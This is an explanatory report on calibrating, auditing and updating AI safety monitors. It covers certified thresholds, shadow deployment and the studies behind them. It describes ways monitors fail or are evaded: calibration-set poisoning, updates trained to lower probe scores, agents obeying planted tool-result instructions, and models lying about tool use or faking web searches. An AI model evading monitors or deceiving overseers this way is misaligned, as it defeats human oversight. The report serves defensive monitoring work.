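|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

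The minimum number of cases is roughly three divided by the budget. With fewer, no threshold taken from the data can meet the requirement, and only a setting that never flags anything is sure to stay within budget.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) derived this rule for classifiers of any kind in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They also simulated the more common practice of choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of the negatives in a sample. The actual false positive rate exceeded 5% in about half of 1,000 simulated datasets, because a rate measured on a sample is about as likely to be too low as too high. Using five-fold cross-validation did not make this less frequent.

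The minimum leaves no room for even one false alarm in calibration, so it often forces a very high threshold and low recall. With more cases, the developer can allow some. If *k* calibration cases score above the threshold, the chance that the true rate exceeds *a* is at most the probability of *k* or fewer successes in *n* trials, each with probability *a*. For a budget of 1% at 95% confidence:

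| Harmless calibration cases | False alarms allowed | Share of cases |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| 473 | 1 | 0.21% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% |

With 10,000 cases, the developer can use almost the whole budget and so set a lower threshold. This may catch many more harmful cases, although the calculation doesn't guarantee any level of recall.

### Messages from one conversation

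The formula assumes that cases are independent, but messages from the same conversation usually aren't. Suppose the developer calibrates on 299 harmless messages from 13 conversations of 23 messages each. In the extreme case, all the messages in a conversation get the same score, so the developer has only 13 independent scores. The probability that the true false positive rate is above 1% is then 88% (0.99^13), but the developer believes this probability is 5%.

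False alarms on single messages also add up over a conversation, so the developer should calibrate on whole conversations. Each harmless conversation counts as one example, and its score is the highest score of any message in it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical methods for raising an alarm while a model is still writing, and finds a single calibrated threshold simple and effective. It adds that such a monitor can be no better than the scores it uses.

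Conversations can depend on one another too. If one customer supplies 200 of the 299 conversations, or a program generated them from five templates, the developer has far less evidence than the formula assumes. It is safer to take one conversation from each customer or template, or to use only the highest score in each group.

### How few positives make recall uncertain

Developers set this kind of threshold without using harmful cases, but the test set still needs enough of them to measure recall. If a monitor catches 9 of 10 harmful cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 900 of 1,000, the interval narrows to 88% to 92%. These intervals also assume that the cases are independent, so a developer who tests on a thousand prompts built from ten jailbreak templates learns little about recall on an eleventh template.

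### Gao's audit of activation monitors

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) applied these rules to monitors that read a language model's activations. In each of four settings, Gao compared an activation monitor with one that used only the text and other information visible at the same moment, and with a joint monitor that combined the two. Gao used separate calibration data to set thresholds, at 95% confidence, for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, and required recall of at least 80% at each limit.

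In the Models Under Pressure setting, the monitor judges whether a prompt concerns a high-stakes situation. In LASR, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before the model writes anything. In AgentDojo, an agent has just read a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent will fail at a task in a customer-management program.

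| Setting and monitor | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | Recall (false alarms), 5% budget | Recall (false alarms), 10% budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| LASR, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, last-token activations | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo, mean activations | 100 | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 10.5% (0%) |
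| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

None of the monitors reached 80% recall at both budgets. The widest gap between AUROC and recall was in AgentDojo, where a monitor that averaged activations over the whole input had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. Gao had designated this monitor as secondary before the test. Its AUROC was measured on single attempts at a task and its recall on cases of up to ten attempts, so part of the gap may come from this difference.

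The main AgentDojo monitors had a different problem. At the 10% setting, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and joint monitors in 15 (20.0%). For the activation monitor, Gao had allowed four false alarms among 100 calibration cases, which should have kept the true rate below 9%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17%, so the two sets almost certainly differed. The activations weren't the cause, because the text monitor did as badly.

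In ST-WebAgentBench, the calibration data contained only 23 independent harmless task templates. The formula requires 29 for a budget of 10% and 59 for 5%, so Gao set no threshold. With 23, the lowest budget the developer could certify is 12.2%. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, and Gao rightly doesn't count that as success. The shortage would be easy to overlook because the test runs alone gave 2,237 moments to score, but they covered only 28 harmless templates.

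AUROC was also a poor guide to choosing between monitors. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a monitor to do well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. When the training targeted the 5% setting instead, recall fell from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the method isn't yet reliable.

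The AgentDojo results depend heavily on whether the unit is a case or a single attempt. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any harmless attempt, and as a detection if it flagged any unsafe one, so 31 of the 82 cases counted in both groups. This suits a system that retries tasks, but most agents attempt a task once. When Gao used a single attempt per case and set new thresholds, the text monitor's recall at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used.

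The AgentDojo test also had too few unsafe cases. Gao had decided in advance that it needed 40, and labelled the result as insufficiently supported when it had 38. Catching none of 38 is compatible with a true recall of up to 9%. The test covered one kind of attack and one agent model, with activations from a single layer. At the 5% setting, every detection by the main monitors came from tasks in the workplace chat app Slack. The text monitor's false positive rate on those tasks was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

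The other two settings used older benchmarks whose results Gao had already seen. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, but leaving them out lowered the joint monitor's recall by only about one percentage point. Adding activations to the visible information raised recall at the 5% setting by 26 percentage points in Models Under Pressure and 11 in LASR. The audit is therefore good evidence that developers should test the threshold as well as the ranking, but weak evidence about how often activation monitors fail.

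### When calibration data differ from the traffic

A certified threshold keeps the false positive rate within its limit only if the calibration cases and the traffic come from the same distribution. Several recent tests show that the rate can change when they don't. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that monitors with thresholds set to flag 1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

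Larger differences between datasets had larger effects. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports on classifiers of unsafe images with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on one benchmark. On a second benchmark, the false positive rate was 16% to 17%. Adjusting the scores to work better as probabilities didn't help, and the rate was still 17% to 20%.

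*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives a more extreme example, from a monitor that compares texts for similarity. Its threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two AI models. If those replies had been drawn independently from the later traffic, the developer could have been 95% confident that each model's true false alarm rate was below about 1.6%. The monitor was then tested on 192 new harmless replies per model, with different request templates and document formats. It flagged 7.8% of them for the first model and 35.9% for the second. The strict threshold had also cut recall for the first model from 11 of 19 cases to 1 of 19.

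Calibrating on real traffic helps. When Tehabsim and colleagues applied thresholds set on curated prompts to real users' prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% budget. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts carried over better to another, though not exactly. The calibration data also have to match the kind of text the detector will be run on. One detector in Liu's comparison flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs.

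Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often certified thresholds fail when new groups appear. Their classifiers either accept an input or leave it for a person to check, and an error budget limits the error rate among accepted inputs. The rules for setting the threshold are allowed to exceed this budget in at most 10% of trials. In simulated data with six groups, two of the rules exceeded it in at most 1% of trials when every group appeared in both calibration and test data. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the same rules exceeded the budget in 9% to 30% of trials.

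The certified rules still did better than the common practice of choosing a threshold whose measured error rate is just within the budget. With a budget of 5%, that practice exceeded the budget in 49% to 73% of trials, even without any new groups.

In tests on real data, the hardest groups caused most of the overruns. For a detector of AI-generated images, one certified rule exceeded a 20% budget in every trial where the three hardest image generators were all missing from calibration, and in no trial where at most one of them was missing. Trials missing all three were rare enough that the overall rate of overruns was only 6%. A threshold calibrated on a mix of easy and hard groups is right on average, but it fails if the traffic contains more of the hard ones.

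Zhou and Wang tried setting a separate threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest. In the simulation with a 10% error budget, this reduced the share of trials that exceeded the budget from 27% to 1%, but it also reduced the share of inputs that the classifier accepted from 62% to 2%. These percentages don't apply to safety monitors, because the data were machine sounds and images and the budget limited the error rate among accepted inputs, not the false positive rate. The same mechanism still affects monitors, because their harmless traffic also consists of easy and hard groups in changing proportions.

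A developer can test for this by leaving one product, language or customer group out of calibration and measuring the false positive rate on it. If that rate is far above the allowed level, a launch in a new market will probably cause the same problem. Updating the guarded model can also invalidate a threshold.

### Labelling fewer cases

Checking a threshold on real traffic takes a lot of labelling when positives are rare, because a random sample contains few of them. Stratified sampling makes better use of the same labelling effort. The developer divides the traffic into groups, called strata, labels a random sample from each, and weights each group's results by the group's size.

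Suppose the developer sorts a million conversations by the monitor's score and labels 1,000 of them:

| Score | Conversations | Labelled | Weight of each label | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 10,000 | 250 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Medium | 90,000 | 350 | 257 | 1 | 257 |
| Low | 900,000 | 400 | 2,250 | 0 | 0 |

Each labelled conversation's weight is the number of conversations it represents, such as 10,000 / 250 = 40 for the high scores. The total is 1,057 harmful conversations, a base rate of about 0.11%. If the true numbers are 800, 180 and 20, this design has a standard error of 0.035 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for a simple random sample of 1,000. The random sample would need to be about eight times as large to be as precise.

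Recall is still uncertain. If the monitor flags only the high-scoring group, its estimated recall is 800 / 1,057, or 76%. A second harmful conversation in the medium sample would lower the estimate to 61%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Finding no harmful conversations among the 400 sampled from the low-scoring group is also compatible with a rate of up to 0.75%, or about 6,700 missed conversations. The gain in precision therefore depends on almost all low-scoring conversations being harmless.

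Importance sampling gives each conversation its own chance of selection, usually based on its score, and corrects for this with a weight. The weight is *p* / *q*, where *p* is the chance of selecting the conversation in a uniform draw and *q* is the chance actually used. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations have high scores, and the developer makes half of the draws from those 100 and half from the other 900. Then *q* is 0.5% for each high-scoring conversation and 0.056% for each of the others. Since *p* is 0.1%, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8.

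If 100 draws include ten harmful conversations with high scores, each weighted 0.2, and one with a low score, weighted 1.8, the estimated base rate is (10 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8) / 100, or 3.8%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 11%.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined stratified and importance sampling by sampling certain scores more heavily within each stratum. They tested this on a private Amazon dataset of 342,035 cases, where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time. With 500 labels, stratified sampling reduced the mean squared error of the estimated error rate by a factor of 2.57 compared with random sampling, importance sampling by a factor of 4.18, and the combination by a factor of 6.32. A random sample would have needed about 3,200 labels to match the combination.

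The gains were much smaller on some other datasets. On a small breast-cancer dataset, importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores poorly predicted the classifier's mistakes. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, dividing the cases by predicted digit made no difference. The study measured overall error rates, but recall is harder to estimate because it depends only on the harmful cases.

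Both methods are risky if the developer samples by the tested monitor's own score. Harmful conversations that the monitor misses have low scores, so they have a small chance of selection and a very large weight if selected. Sampling by a second detector's score reduces this risk if the two make different mistakes. Every conversation also needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of conversation that the developer never samples.

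## Checking the estimate against live traffic

Even a developer who has carefully split, weighted and calibrated the test data has only a forecast of how the monitor will perform. The developer can test this forecast against live traffic, but some parts of the forecast take far more labelling to check than others.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports a typical pre-launch result. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration used synthetic prompts to test a classifier that detects conversations about building nuclear weapons. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. If such a test contained 1,000 harmless prompts, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. On a service where almost nobody asks how to build a nuclear weapon, nearly all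 the alarms could be false.

### Running the monitor silently

In silent running, or shadow deployment, the monitor records what it would have flagged but takes no action. The developer freezes the monitor and threshold, writes down the expected number of alarms, and then compares this with the number the monitor records.

For the example monitor, with a million conversations a day and a base rate of 0.1%, the forecast is 10,890 alarms a day, of which 900 are true. If the monitor raises about 31,000 instead, the false positive rate may have tripled, as in the earlier example, or abuse may have risen 23-fold. Reading a hundred randomly chosen alarms would show which, because about three would be true in the first case and about 68 in the second.

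It is better to check the estimate against live traffic before the monitor starts blocking, because blocking changes the traffic. Users rephrase refused requests, attackers learn what gets through, and a blocked conversation ends before reviewers can see where it was going. Running the monitor without blocking avoids these effects, but for the same reason it can't show how attackers will respond once the monitor acts.

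Any older safeguards should stay on during the silent run, and staff should deal with serious alarms by hand. But if an older filter already blocks the obvious attacks, the new monitor is tested mostly on attacks the filter missed. Its recall on these may be much lower than on all attacks.

### Why reviewing alarms doesn't measure recall

Reviewing a random sample of alarms is a good way to measure precision. If reviewers read 500 of the example monitor's alarms and find 41 true ones, its estimated precision is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 11%.

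The same review shows almost nothing about recall. A monitor that raises 900 true alarms in a million conversations has 90% recall if 1,000 of the conversations are harmful, and 10% recall if 9,000 are. Precision is 8.3% either way, and the number of alarms differs by less than 1%. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read conversations that the monitor didn't flag.

At a base rate of 0.1%, about one in 9,900 of the example monitor's unflagged conversations is harmful, so a random audit needs a lot of reading:

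| Unflagged conversations read | Misses found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 36% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

An audit of 1,000 conversations will probably find no misses. That result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 missed conversations per million, and so with recall as low as 23%. An audit of 100,000 conversations that finds ten misses puts recall between about 83% and 95%. At two minutes per conversation, the larger audit would take one person nearly two years of full-time work.

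A second person should reread every conversation the reviewers mark, as with base-rate estimates. If the reviewers wrongly marked one harmless conversation in a thousand, they would add about 100 false misses to the ten real ones.

A small random audit can still detect a large failure. If harmful conversations rose to 1% of unflagged traffic, reading 1,000 unflagged conversations would find about ten of them. A small audit would miss a narrower failure, such as a software fault that stopped the monitor from reading a language used in 5% of harmful conversations. Stratified sampling can reduce the number of conversations reviewers need to read. The developer can also plant known attacks in the traffic and count how many the monitor flags. This reveals broken logging and truncated inputs as well as model errors, but it measures recall only on attacks the developer already knows about.

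According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every human turn from the unfiltered period for harmful biological content. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

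That is reassuring about the 62 transcripts, but how reassuring it is about the other chats depends on the scan's recall. A random audit would have been a weak check at this scale, because even if staff had read 3,000 unflagged chats and found nothing harmful, up to one chat in a thousand, or 133,000 in total, could still have been harmful. The red-teaming exercises offer a more practical check, since their transcripts contain many requests the scan should have flagged. The share it did flag would give a rough estimate of recall, at least for the kinds of attack red-teamers try.

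### Alarm counts and changes in the base rate

It is tempting to use the number of alarms as a measure of how much abuse there is. For the example monitor, this works badly:

| Base rate | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | All alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 | 15.3% |

Harmful conversations have doubled, but alarms have risen by only 8%. Chance alone would change a daily count of this size by about 1%, so the developer might notice the rise. But an increase in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.09% would produce the same rise, and a school holiday or a new product feature could easily cause such an increase.

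The percentage rise in alarms is roughly the percentage rise in harmful conversations multiplied by the monitor's precision, so alarm counts are much more useful when most alarms are true. If the monitor had a false positive rate of 0.01% and the same recall, its precision would be 90%, and doubling the base rate would raise the number of alarms by 90%.

A developer with a less precise monitor can review the same number of randomly chosen alarms each week. Among 500 alarms, the number of true ones would rise from about 41 to about 76, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. This only works for attacks that the monitor catches. If a new jailbreak gets past it every time, neither the number of alarms nor their precision will change.

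### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most detailed public comparison of forecast and actual rates covers how often models misbehave, not how well a monitor detects misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies showing each kind was the forecast for the new model. After release, the team ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

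Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's interface, and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover those uses.

They compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of test prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods had to predict whether each of nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. Over three releases, this gave 27 comparisons:

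| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The headline result of 92% against 54% comes from the first row. Large changes matter most, so this is reasonable to report, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change that much. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts in that row were ties on extremist content, where the tests found no unsafe replies from any model. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ties still show a weakness of small test sets, which can't measure a change in something so rare.

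Forecasting the size of each rate was harder. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast would correlate well, though, because the rates differ by a factor of hundreds between kinds of misbehaviour.

A stricter test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that nothing will change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better on average (*p* = 0.66). Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, were:

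| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Realised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count, which gives common misbehaviours a lot of influence. The simulation's large error in forecasting fabricated facts cancelled out its success in forecasting lies about tools. With fabricated facts excluded, the simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast on average. The study found no overall advantage for the simulation, but 20 categories are too few to rule one out.

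The largest error, 21-fold, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall sharply, but it more than tripled.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the conversations and the model are the same, any difference between the rate in these replies and the rate in production must come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behave differently. They also compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies in the older model's conversations to measure the effect of changes in what users ask. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the environment errors came from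 a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software used in production, and has since fixed it.

The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts in predicting rates was not statistically significant in the first set (*p* = 0.13), but it was significant in the second (*p* = 0.006). It was also significant in a final version (*p* = 0.047), but the team doesn't treat that result as confirmatory because the final version corrected mistakes found after the team had seen the outcomes.

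The simulated conversations resembled real use much more closely than conventional evaluations did. A language model classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of conventional evaluations. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files and websites. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, another language model simulated the tools. At first, a judge shown one real run and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model was given the original tool results, a copy of the code, a database of past tool calls and read-only network access.

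Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can run a similar simulation on WildChat, a set of older public conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic.

A monitor's developer can use the same design by running the frozen monitor on last month's conversations, publishing the expected rates, and checking them against next month's. The developer should always include the no-change forecast, since a complicated forecast that can't beat it is of little use. One weakness of the design also carries over. The same grader produced both the forecast and the realised rates, so they could agree closely even if the grader made the same mistakes in both.

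### Snowflake's reviewed alarms

Few companies publish what they find when they review live alarms, and those that do are reporting on their own products. The data company Snowflake tested a detector of dangerous agent activity on a snapshot of its internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions:

| Result of review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
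| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision is therefore 3.4% if only the confirmed cases count, and 8.0% if every unresolved case also turns out to be real. Most of the false alarms were legitimate work that looked risky, such as security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake says these findings don't measure accuracy in production, partly because the detector selected the cases. For the same reason, the findings can't be used to measure recall.

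In another account of its detector, Snowflake describes two trials that used extra context, such as each employee's permissions. One trial covered about 6,000 sessions from staff doing red-teaming and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into systems). The detector at first found potentially risky activity by all of these users, but raised no alerts after taking their permissions into account. The other trial covered about 12,000 agent runs by ordinary engineers. The detector flagged three people, one of whom had an agent that had actually gone wrong. This result is compatible with a precision anywhere from 1% to 91%.

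The company also had three reasoning models review every run, including those the detector had judged benign, and sent disagreements to human reviewers. This is a sensible way to look for misses at a reasonable cost, but it can't find harmful runs that all three models consider harmless. Having people review a random sample of the runs on which the models agreed would show roughly how many there are.

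Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 internal agent runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. A small team could read all of those. Applying the 3.4% precision to these flags would be a mistake, because the reviewed sessions may have come from a different version of the detector and a different mix of work.

### Anthropic's self-assessment monitor

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

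The monitor has been running since June 2026. According to Business Today, it covers a large share of Claude's traffic and flags conversations for further investigation without blocking them, so Anthropic can compare it with other methods while its existing safeguards stay on.

On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another AI system, so it equals true recall only if that system flagged every harmful conversation and no harmless ones.

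Suppose the stronger classifier catches a share *R* of all harmful conversations, and self-assessment catches 78% of those and a share *m* of the rest. Its true recall is then

0.78 × *R* + *m* × (1 − *R*).

If *R* is 80%, true recall could be anywhere from 62% (if self-assessment catches none of the rest) to 82% (if it catches all). Two models from the same company probably miss some of the same things, which would put true recall towards the lower end. But Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If the stronger classifier was one of those methods, the comparison would have counted some of these correct detections as false positives.

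At a base rate of 0.1%, a classifier with 78% recall and a 1% false positive rate would produce alarms of which only 7% were true. That may be acceptable for a system that ranks conversations for later review, but it would be far too low for one that blocks users.

The model that holds the conversation also judges it, so the monitor changes with every new version of Claude. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since better models should give better assessments. But the figures for Fable 5 may not apply to its successors, and a jailbreak that fools the model may also affect its assessment.

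The probe-based version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic in its shadow deployment, which is the latest published live-traffic figure for these classifiers. A low average can hide a high rate for one group. If biology questions made up 0.1% of traffic and received all the flags, half of all biology questions would be flagged.

Outside tests of Fable 5's safeguards show how large such differences can be. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the model refused about 35% of the tasks. These figures don't contradict the 0.05%, because they come from specialised questions and perhaps from different classifiers, but a biologist would learn much more from them about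 what to expect.

Privacy rules can make live checks harder. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a test version of a service that looks for misuse across many requests by business customers. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic can't read the flagged transcripts, so the customer's own security team reviews them and reports back. Anthropic can estimate precision from those reports, but only if customers judge cases consistently. Estimating recall would also require customers to read unflagged conversations.

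### When the underlying model changes

A probe reads the activations of the model it guards, so updating that model changes the probe's inputs even if every prompt stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured the effect on 16 updates of publicly available models. Shire and Kim trained a linear probe on each old model, set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and then ran the same probe with the same threshold on the updated model.

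The study ran 18 tests in two groups of nine, with some updates tested on two datasets. In the first group, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight tests. In the second, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The groups differed both in the kind of update and in how the model received the prompts, so the study can't show which difference made the first group's results worse.

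In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a million harmless conversations, that is about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,100. Yet the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags 15% of harmless prompts. The scores of harmful prompts also rise by 1.3, so the order of the scores and the AUROC don't change.

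The developer can detect this without new labels by storing the harmless prompts used to set the threshold and rescoring them with the new model. The share that now exceeds the threshold gives the new false positive rate. With 1,000 stored prompts, a 1% rate means only about ten alarms, and chance can easily change that number by three or more. Shire and Kim therefore also estimated the rate from the mean and standard deviation of all the stored prompts' scores, which uses more of the data.

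They compared this check with two others, using probes on many layers of the models from the first group. They counted a probe as damaged if its false positive rate had doubled or halved:

| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | not given here |
| Estimated false positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| General test for a change in scores | more than 91.8% | 54.3% |

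The general test, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of scores. It raised so many false alarms because it reacts to changes anywhere in the scores, including far below the threshold, where they don't affect what the probe flags.

Choosing a new threshold on the stored harmless prompts is a simple repair. It brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of the first group. However, the stored prompts must be secure. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false positive budget, ten may score above the threshold. If an attacker replaces ten of the stored prompts with harmful ones that score very high, those ten use up the budget and raise the threshold to their level. In the study, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

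An attacker who controls the update is harder to detect. Shire and Kim trained updates to lower the probe's scores on one category of harm. The attack worked on one of the three categories they tried, in three of five attempts, and neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated false positive rate revealed it. Testing the probe on labelled harmful prompts from all three categories did reveal it, but they added this check only after seeing the results. A developer should therefore keep some labelled harmful prompts and measure recall on each category after every update.

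Sahoo, Jain and colleagues report a much larger failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. A safety classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance, when they changed the direction of its input embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) by about one degree. The perturbations were synthetic, so this shows that the classifier is fragile but not that real updates would have the same effect. In the real updates that Shire and Kim tested, the probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before, but the threshold failed.

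The experiment is more useful as a warning about confidence scores. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence. A developer monitoring only average confidence could easily have missed that the classifier had stopped working.

### New users and new attacks

New users mostly affect the false positive rate, because they bring new kinds of harmless traffic. Before opening a service to hospitals, for example, the developer can run the monitor silently on a pilot group and compare the alarm rate with the forecast. Rescoring stored prompts won't help, since they come from existing users.

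New attacks mostly affect recall, and a developer can't detect that effect from alarm counts or stored harmless prompts. When a new jailbreak appears, the developer has to collect or write examples of it and test the monitor on them. To catch slower changes, the developer needs to test the monitor regularly on recent labelled attacks. When Piet and colleagues left a detector unchanged for nine months, its miss rate rose without any sign from the detector itself.

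### Can a developer detect decline without labels?

Developers would like to be warned automatically, from unlabelled traffic alone, when a monitor becomes less accurate. Common methods compare recent inputs, scores or confidence levels with older ones. These methods can detect large changes in harmless traffic but are weak at detecting changes in rare attacks.

At a base rate of 0.1%, changes in harmful conversations can produce a gap of at most 0.001 in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, even if every harmful conversation's score drops from the top of the range to the bottom. For a gap that small to be statistically significant at the 5% level, the developer would need about 3.7 million conversations from before the change and as many from after it. With samples that large, trivial changes in harmless traffic, such as more homework questions in September, would also be statistically significant.

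The "temporal corpus" experiment in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tests alarms on a sudden change, which is the easiest kind to detect, so it provides little evidence about whether they would detect a slow change in attacks that remain rare. Alarms that run continuously also accumulate false warnings. A daily test at the 5% level would raise about 18 a year even if nothing changed.

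Adjusting the threshold automatically from unlabelled traffic is riskier still. One such method moves the threshold after an update so that the monitor flags the same share of traffic as before. Shire and Kim found that an attacker could exploit this by adding high-scoring harmful prompts to the traffic used for the adjustment. When these prompts made up 2% of that traffic, the probe flagged only 0.9% to 1.8% of harmful prompts afterwards.

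A warning from a check that doesn't use labels is a good reason to label a fresh sample, but the next scheduled test is still worth running if no warning appears.

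## Building and judging a benchmark

A developer who retests a monitor every month, or compares it with a competitor's, needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of cases with rules for scoring them. A benchmark can have any of the faults of a developer's own test, and everyone who uses a faulty benchmark gets the same misleading results.

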